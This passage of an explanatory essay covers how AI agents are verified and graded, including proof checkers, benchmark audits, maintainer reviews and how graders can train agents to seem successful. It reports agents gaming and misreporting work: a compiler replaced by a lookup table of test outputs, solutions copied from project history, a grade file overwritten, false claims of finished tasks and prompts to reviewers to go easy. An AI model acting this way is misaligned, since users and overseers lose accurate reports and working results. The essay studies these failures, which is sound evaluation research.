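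The intermediate theorems need much less human attention. If an agent misstates one of the 29,500, either Lean can still derive the final theorem from what the agents proved, or it reports an error. So a mathematician who wants to know whether the final theorem is true can concentrate on its statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms. Checking whether the *original published proof* was correct also requires comparing the intermediate statements with those in the articles.

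A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Anthropic ran its own proof through a second, independently written kernel, which guards against a bug that affects only one kernel.

### Errors in the answer key

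Many tasks have exact answers but no formal proof, so evaluators compare the agent's answer with one an expert worked out earlier. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and their solutions, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and calculation tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of less than $3 each.

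Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more answers wrong. When they reviewed these answers with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

The researchers found these false negatives by investigating disagreements. The same procedure can't find a mistake shared by the expert and the agent, since their answers would match. If researchers recheck only the answers they marked wrong, an agent's score can go up but never down. A fairer audit would also recheck a sample of the answers they marked right.

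The one problem that Astra failed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. Whoever sets a problem like this can start from the equation and generate the curve, so they have information the agent lacks. The intended solution also departs somewhat from the question's wording. No other model solved the problem, and it is unclear how much their failure reflects their ability in physics.

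Chandra and colleagues also had to make the answers easy to compare. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and using a language model to decide whether two formulas match would have added another source of error. The researchers therefore gave the agents values to put into their formulas and graded the resulting numbers.

This made the grading more exact but sometimes narrowed what it tested. One question originally covered how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material, both for slow axions and for those moving close to the speed of light. The final version requires numbers only for slow axions, so an agent with the wrong formula for fast ones could still pass.

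### Open-ended work

A calculation with a definite answer comes late in a research project. Physicists first have to construct a theory, choose a question worth asking about it, and turn the question into something they can calculate. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents are much weaker at this earlier work. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that people may find uninteresting. They are also poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that others' experiences may differ.

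They also point out that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but haven't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. This could be partly because an agent can test a mathematical proof with a checker as it works. A new physical theory has to agree with experiments that perhaps nobody has done yet, and physicists have to find it interesting enough to pursue.

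In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar pattern across AI research, with a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their own test, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

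Those rejections are evidence of a gap, but one round of testing can't show that the gap is widening. Performance on open-ended tasks could be improving quickly and still be below the standard for publication. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is widening.

Exact grading can also make agents look less capable than they are. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that can be precisely specified and automatically graded, which may overstate what agents can do in practice. But benchmarks also tend to use small budgets and short time limits, which may understate their abilities.

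Expert reviewers make mistakes too, and in open-ended work it is hard to find out how many. Lean exposed problems in published group theory, and Astra's calculations led physicists to errors in their own solutions, because both cases had a definite answer to check against. There is no such answer to whether a paper was worth publishing. Researchers can measure how often reviewers agree with each other, though reviewers with the same training may share the same blind spots. They can also wait to see whether other scientists use the paper's results, but that could take years, and by then the agent that wrote the paper would be out of date.

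## When the outside check is itself only a stand-in

An airline's database can show whether an agent issued a refund, and a test suite can show whether a repaired program gives the right answers. But the customer also wanted correct information about the airline's rules, and the program's maintainers wanted code they could work with for years. The database and the tests are proxies for what these people wanted, so an agent can pass the outside check without achieving it.

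### Tests and maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a popular test of coding agents, with 500 problems reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and a program then tests the result. In March 2026, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated whether the maintainers who decide what goes into such projects would accept the patches that pass.

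Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on the GitHub website, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (35 points without it), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

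Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported fault. A patch that doesn't fix the fault is a false positive by any standard, but a clumsy patch that works is one only if the goal was code the project would keep. Someone who needed a quick repair for their own use might be happy with it.

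The test scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores. If this difference is real, the tests are becoming a worse guide over time. METR considers the evidence weak because the difference has a standard error of 5.5 points, falls to 4 points when only models that led the field at release are compared, and is reversed in one of the three projects.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so current agents may do better. METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, reported a similar result on 18 tasks. An agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was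 ready to merge.

The maintainers' decision is also a proxy. They rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, although they rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to acceptable.

### How many passes are genuine

As in the apricot example, a verifier's passes are less reliable when the agent succeeds less often. If $g$ is the share of attempts that achieve the intended outcome, and $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are again the false-positive and false-negative rates, the share of passes that are genuine is

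$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g(1-\rho^-)}{g(1-\rho^-) + (1-g)\rho^+}$$

Suppose a test suite passes 95% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones, and an agent makes 1,000 attempts. If 30% of them are good, the suite passes 285 good attempts and 140 bad ones, so 67% of the attempts that pass are good. If the tasks are harder and only 2% of the attempts are good, the suite passes 19 good attempts and 196 bad ones, so only 9% of the attempts that pass are good.

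If the attempts are independent, letting the agent retry until one passes doesn't make that pass any more likely to be genuine, so the figures stay at 67% and 9%. On the harder tasks, allowing ten tries instead of one raises the chance of a pass from about 22% to 91%. The user's chance of getting a good result rises from 2% to 8%, and the chance of getting a bad result that looks good rises from 20% to 83%.

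When tasks vary in difficulty, retrying lowers the share of passes that are genuine. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 2% chance on each of another 50. After one attempt at each, about 32 tasks have a pass, and 15 of those passes (48%) are genuine. If the agent retries until every task has a pass, 38 of the 100 passes are genuine. The easier tasks tend to pass early, so the extra attempts go mostly to harder tasks, where a pass is probably false.

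Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) state in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that retrying can't reduce the probability that a passing solution is wrong. It therefore can't raise accuracy above a fixed ceiling, however much computing power one uses. If a strong model's single attempts are right more often than a weak model's *passing* attempts, the weak model can't match the strong one by retrying. The ceiling disappears only if the verifier never passes a wrong solution, as with a proof checker.

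They measured this on two sets of short programming problems, using the standard tests as the verifier and a much larger collection of tests to check whether a solution was really correct. One problem was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often, and for some models the share of passing solutions that were wrong rose sharply with the number of attempts.

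Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when it is best to stop trying. If an undetected bug does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. If the harm is great enough, the best number of attempts is zero. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so these limits are out of date, but the ceiling applies to any model whose retries are independent.

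*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a stronger model also produces fewer wrong answers. In the example above, suppose a better agent succeeds 60% of the time, but its failures are more plausible, so 40% of them pass instead of 20%. Then 78% of its passes are genuine, compared with 67% for the weaker agent. Its failures would have to pass 70% of the time before its passes became as unreliable as the weaker agent's. Adding more model judges may not help, since the paper also finds that this can make wrong answers more likely to pass when the judges share blind spots.

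### Tests the agent can see

Real coding agents rarely make independent attempts. They run the tests, see which ones fail, and revise the code. The agent may find and repair the fault, or it may only write code that passes those particular tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference on 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the first set, which tested features one at a time. The hidden set tested the same features in combination and added no new requirements. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden ones, the gap is

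$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely. In one run, an agent built a database program that passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of its hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and these parts didn't share the information needed for a query that used all three.

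Another agent, which was supposed to write a C compiler, instead wrote a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned their correct outputs from a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded that compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

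The gap was smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest had one. It also tended to be larger for larger programs. When the reference solution was ten times as large, the 90th percentile of the gap was about 27 points higher, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more time to search didn't reliably reduce the gap, and in several cases the gap grew.

Deliberate tricks like the lookup table were rare, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Much of the gap may come from agents that tried to build a working program and couldn't. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do more of that task once the tests required it. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed for several other tasks. Whether the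 gap came from tricks or failed attempts, the visible score would have misled a developer who relied on it.

### Why a fixed verifier loses value

*SpecBench* suggests that better models rely less on gaps in the tests. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a verifier loses value if it stays the same while models improve. The team reasons that every verifier leaves something out, because people can't fully specify what they want in advance and often notice an omission only when they see a result that exploits it. A model trained against the verifier may learn to exploit what is missing, or it may pass almost every check, so the score no longer distinguishes better work from worse.

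The team looks for three properties in a verifier and finds that the usual kinds each lack one:

| Verifier | Cheap enough for training | Covers most of the intention | Hard to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No | Fairly |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is somewhat generous to the human experts, given how METR's maintainers treated patches that their own projects had accepted.

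The Qwen Team also describes how agents responded after it closed a loophole. It had removed later changes from each project's recorded history so that agents couldn't find the human repair there. Agents still searched the history in 21% of runs, but those runs passed slightly less often than average. In 4% of runs, agents found the solution elsewhere, such as on the internet, and 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% overall.

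The team then filtered out badly designed tasks and monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of problems solved by cheating fell from 29% to 0.6%, and the rate solved legitimately rose from 40% to 61%. These figures include only the cheating the team could recognise. They support the team's recommendation to keep improving verifiers alongside models, but don't prove its stronger claim that no fixed verifier can stay effective.

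*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) audits 3,810 runs from several generations of models, each of which had passed one of five benchmarks. The paper calls a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't show the ability that the task was meant to test. Some unearned passes result only from a weak verifier. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut, or misrepresented its work, in a way that bore on the grade.

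The table shows the share of passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, that had at least one confirmed violation. Each row lists models in order of release.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In most of these violations, the agent copied the human solution from the project's recorded history. The rise fits the Qwen Team's argument, since newer models made more use of a loophole that had always been there. The fall in the latest models shows that more capable models don't necessarily exploit it more. But Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the agents worked under different conditions and some may not have had access to the history or the internet.

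A model that stops cheating on a task may then fail it, which removes the task from the count. This explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models, because on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the violation rate still fell from 67% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1. Violations were also much less common on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where reported rates ranged from 0% to 13%.

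Language models classified the runs, and the human check on them was small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand, using three categories, and agreed on 31. The models gave the same label as the researchers in all 31.

Repairing a benchmark can be harder than finding the fault. Luo and colleagues blocked the route to a protected solution in one task and confirmed that the recorded trick no longer worked. They then ran new agents on the repaired task, and in one of seven attempts an agent found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the system. They removed this copy too, and no agent reached the protected material in the next attempts.

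Developers can also look for such faults before they release a benchmark. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes attacks that succeeded on early versions of its own verifiers. In one, a background program overwrote the file that held the grade. In another, stored answers made code look 194 times faster, while the legitimate reference solution was 38 times faster. On the repaired benchmark, where agents must extend their own code through 5 to 15 successive requests, the best of nine frontier models completed only 18.5% of its runs. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

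### Tests that reject good work

A proxy can also be too strict. Overly strict tests were one of the two main reasons OpenAI gave when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

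The flawed problems found in this audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The other main reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. Together, the two faults can make a pass misleading, because when a test requires something that the problem description doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original repair has an advantage over an equally skilled one that doesn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and while reasoning about one of them, it recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

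These flaws could also affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 problems. They found wrongly rejected work in only one problem, so METR's gap may be slightly too large. This doesn't conflict with OpenAI's audit, which covered problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are more likely.

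OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks have overly strict tests, but some have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The best score had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

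### A correct database and a misinformed customer

A customer service agent can leave the database correct even though it followed a faulty procedure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied airline and retail tasks in tau-bench, a test closely related to tau2-bench. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it ends in the right state but the agent broke a rule, misstated a policy, invented information, claimed an action it hadn't taken, or ignored what the customer wanted or asked.

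| Model | Retail: original success | Retail: without corrupt successes | Airline: original success | Airline: without corrupt successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original measure but lower under the stricter one. Mistral-Large-3's most common errors included wrong refund calculations and invented flight details, which can mislead a customer even when the database is correct.

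The stricter measure uses GPT-5 as the judge, including for GPT-5's own runs. Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% or more for each model. They did not check the successes it had cleared, so it may have missed some corrupt ones. The measure also treats every violation as equally serious, though an airline might accept a badly worded explanation of a rule but not a refund that the rule forbids.

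Some successes were accidents of the test. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry the action out. In some of these cases, the database was nonetheless in the state the test required.

### More code than software

The difference between what is easy to count and what people want also affects measurements of AI's usefulness. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, the number of lines of code rose to about 17 times its previous level. Developers made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes to a program, and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

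Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate a separate effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, because these agents can't release software directly.

Much of the extra code may be good. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that AI produces and this human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let $X$ be the amount of code, $H$ the amount of human work and $Y$ the output, and give the two inputs equal weight:

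$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and $H$ stays there, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

A release is still a proxy for software that people use. In four large online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no users. We can't tell from the data whether the apps are poor or people need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which might be useful even though it isn't in the app stores.

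## How training can teach agents to look successful

Developers use test suites and other graders both to evaluate agents and to train them. A weak suite that passes a bad program during evaluation gives the developer one misleading score. When the same suite supplies the reward in training, passing bad programs may also make the model more likely to write them, and this tendency can persist after training ends.

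### From a grader's mistakes to an agent's habits

The process has three steps:

1. The agent attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts. Some succeed and others only look successful, but the grader can't tell them apart and gives both a high score.
2. Training makes both kinds of attempt more likely. Attempts in which the agent admits that it hasn't finished score badly, so they become rarer.
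3. The agent carries what it learned into its work for users, although no grader is scoring it there.

To illustrate the second step, suppose an agent at first completes a task in 30% of its attempts, produces work that looks complete but isn't in 20%, and admits failure in the other 50%. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of a high-scoring attempt relative to a low-scoring one.

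| | Completed | Only looks completed | Admits failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After one round | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| After two rounds | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| In the limit | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The training doubles how often the agent completes the task, but it also doubles the agent's false successes, and the agent no longer reports failure. On a harder task, where the agent starts with 2% real successes and 8% false ones, the same training would end with 20% real and 80% false.

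Real and false successes keep their original ratio here because they earn the same reward. The ratio changes if looking finished earns slightly more reward than finishing, perhaps because the reward includes a small bonus for short work. If the ratio of false to real successes grows 10% each round, then after 20 rounds false successes make up 82% of attempts at the first task.

Some experimental evidence supports the third step. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used invented documents to change what models believed about graders, as in the o3 experiments described earlier. The researchers applied this method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified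 model. Practice at one kind of cheating had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general.

### Three things a model might learn

Even so, a model trained on appearances doesn't necessarily aim at appearances. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its training objective. Let $L$ measure how badly a model does on that objective across all the situations it will meet. Let $\hat f$ be the model that training produces, $f_{\text{data}}$ the one that best fits the training data, $f_{\text{net}}$ the best one the network could represent, and $f^*$ the best possible. The shortfall then has three parts:

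$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f) - L(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{data}}) - L(f_{\text{net}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{net}}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

The optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit, and the approximation error because the network is finite. The estimation error, which matters most here, arises because training covers only a sample of situations. In that sample, a thorough job may always come with a thorough-looking report, just as real apricots always came with button presses.

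The optimisation error can be negative, because a model whose training is stopped early sometimes does better in new situations than one that fits the training data perfectly. Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more, but their main point still holds, because the total shortfall can't be negative and in practice is never exactly zero.

A grader that rewards appearances won't necessarily produce a model that pursues them, just as an honest grader won't necessarily produce an honest model. This mismatch between what training rewards and what the model pursues is a separate problem from an objective that fails to capture what the developer wanted.

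So a flawed grader could leave a model with at least three different things, which the apricot agent can illustrate:

- **Loose habits.** The agent always arranges the plate prettily, because pretty plates once earned more button presses. It would do so even for a customer who can't see.
- **An aim at apparent success.** The agent serves whatever will pass for an apricot. If the customer only looks, that might be a wax one, but if the customer is going to bite it, the agent serves a real one.
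- **An aim at reward.** The agent serves whatever gets the button pressed. If it comes to believe that presses now follow pears, it serves pears to a customer who asked for apricots.

These can produce the same behaviour as long as the grader and the customer want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, which excludes habits that merely happened to earn reward.

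In one of their experiments, two of the o3 checkpoints from before safety training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The later checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the invented documents described graders that reward task completion, and 9% of the time when they described graders that reward honesty. For the earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later checkpoint had already broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it learned from any documents, so the main change was that it behaved honestly more often when the documents described graders that reward honesty. If it had simply had a fixed habit of cutting corners, information about the grader would not have changed its behavior so much.

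Højmark and colleagues add that the same model may seek reward in some contexts but not others. It might think about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training, but follow simpler rules of thumb in conversation.

### Greenblatt's observations

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that agents in everyday use already showed the effects of such training. He drew mainly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He found that on large or loosely specified tasks the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down problems, and that they almost never volunteered doubts about the quality of their work.

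In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it answered that it hadn't. Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers, saw the script fail, and reported that the job was done.

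Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often. Greenblatt attributes most of this to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Early stopping tended to begin after a lot of work, and the newer model could do more before reaching that point. But he also saw Opus 4.6 cheat much more, in well over half of its attempts at some kinds of task. He had started giving it harder tasks at about the time it came out, so the increase may be due to the tasks rather than the model.

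He calls this general pattern apparent-success-seeking. He doesn't think a single coherent goal causes it, and suspects that most of it comes from a patchwork of motives that did well in training. His account combines loose habits with a more general aim of looking successful. He also sees no evidence of deliberate sabotage.

Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but one of his own examples is in tension with this. He didn't let the agent stop until it declared that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes declared this when it wasn't true. He calls that statement a lie, though he can't tell what the model believed at the time.

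### Why a second model helps only partly

An obvious remedy is to have a separate copy of the model review the work. Greenblatt found that this worked reasonably well in simple cases, especially when he told the reviewer not to trust the first agent's description, but less well in the cases where he most needed it.

Agents sometimes gave the reviewers they launched instructions that made the review more lenient. Reviewers could also be too easily persuaded by the first agent's account, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Without such instructions, they were much more likely to miss it. When another model merged several attempts at a problem for him, it didn't make clear that one attempt involved cheating, but it acknowledged this as soon as he asked.

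Reviews can make matters worse when people use them to choose between attempts. The more attempts there are, the more likely the reviewer is to have overrated the one it rates highest, as with the optimiser's curse. Greenblatt saw more cheating when he ran many attempts and kept the best, though he had also used this method on larger tasks.

He estimates that instructions and checks tailored to particular faults resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Zhou's method, which makes a judge commit to its own answer first, did much better on school arithmetic. But it is hard to use on a week of research, because the reviewer would have to redo the work before reading it.

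### The proposed cause and the forecast

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If graders penalised visible failures more than missing work, a model would learn to skip the parts it might get wrong without mentioning them. This matches his observation that agents tended to skip the harder parts of a task. A length penalty, or training that failed any attempt that ran out of space, could also have taught them to stop early.

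Greenblatt infers this from behaviour. He didn't have access to Anthropic's training, and he isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if the developers graded every training task perfectly.

His evidence also comes mostly from his own unusual use of two models, although he considered other people's impressions. He often ran agents unsupervised for long periods, on research tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour, and some users told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less.

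He thinks there is about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost completely disappeared. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, so a model that handles the old tasks well wouldn't confirm them. He also thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about them.

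Results from later models are mixed. When Claude Fable 5 left file reviews unfinished in Smyth and colleagues' study, it usually claimed to have completed them. But Luo and colleagues found far fewer violations on SWE-bench Pro in Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra than in their predecessors. Neither study reproduces Greenblatt's long, unsupervised research projects.

### Training on a leaky test suite

The most direct way to study the cause is to train the same model with a weaker and a stronger grader. Zhang (2026) did this with short Python problems in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, after preregistering the main predictions and analyses. One group of models was rewarded for passing each problem's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems and the five random seeds.

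After 400 training steps, the models trained on the weaker tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward. On new problems, which Zhang graded with the larger sets of tests, they did only 0.2 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.4 points better to 0.7 points worse. The extra reward came with no measurable gain in skill and little measurable harm to it.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set of tests. About 48% were actually wrong. Most of the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the larger set itself. So the weak tests did reward bad work, as the first step of the mechanism requires. In 12% of the groups of attempts in which any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training encouraged only false positives in those groups.

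Yet false positives didn't become a larger share of the rewarded programs as training went on. The same thing happens in the first example above, where real and false successes earn the same reward and keep their ratio. The untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistake, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating. The weak tests seem to have let existing errors through without teaching the models to exploit them. Results were broadly similar for two other model families, and doubling the length of training didn't increase the share of false positives either.

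This counts against the idea that any flaw in a grader will produce an agent that exploits it. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote short functions and had no chance to describe their work or search for a grader. A larger model trained for longer might discover strategies that these models couldn't. Other kinds of grading error can also do more damage. Zhang cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives held back training and sometimes made performance collapse.

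### How often models of 2026 take the shortcut

Other experiments measure what trained models do when a shortcut is available. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni gave agents 89 programming tasks and left each task's reference solution and grading tests where the agent could find them. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files, so the researchers didn't need a model or a person to identify cheating. They ran five models with different instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the files.

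| Model | No extra instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that answers may have leaked | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 60% | 52% | 7% |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and a specific one nearly eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, still opened the files in 16% of runs when the instructions named the folder to leave alone. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers usually don't know in advance which shortcuts exist.

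The first column may overstate how often agents knowingly broke a rule. The researchers say a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the note only explains what the files are for. In one such run, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it, which is poor evidence that it was trying to look successful. But the software recorded only the planted shortcuts, so agents may have taken others.

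The effect of instructions suggests that most of these models weren't acting purely out of habit. It doesn't show whether they were guided by the user's wishes or by what a grader might penalise. The experiment also didn't vary training, so it can't show where the behaviour came from.

In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui gave agents 20 hard problems from three large software projects, after sealing the environment and removing the known solutions so that there was no answer to find. Eight recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, attempted each problem three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Nearly all of the eight looked for an existing solution on at least some problems, while Opus 4.8 essentially never did. More of the eight tended to look for one on the harder problems.

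Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why they kept looking when there was nothing to find, but Gui couldn't inspect or change their training. The models might also have learned it from text about benchmarks or from ordinary engineering, since a programmer with a difficult bug may well check whether someone has already fixed it. The result for Opus 4.8 shows that a capable model needn't behave this way, but not which part of its training made the difference. Gui's software was also built around Anthropic's tools, which might have suited Opus better.

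The two studies also differ in when agents turned to shortcuts. Gui's agents typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when that attempt stalled. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, among the agents that opened the files under the general warning, half first did so in the first quarter of the run. Perhaps agents will use an answer they come across while looking around, but will search for one only when they are stuck.

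How often a model cheats depends on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so only a cheating program can pass, and found cheating rates of 78% to 100%. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark and the least on ImpossibleBench.

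### Commercial pressure, ability and skill

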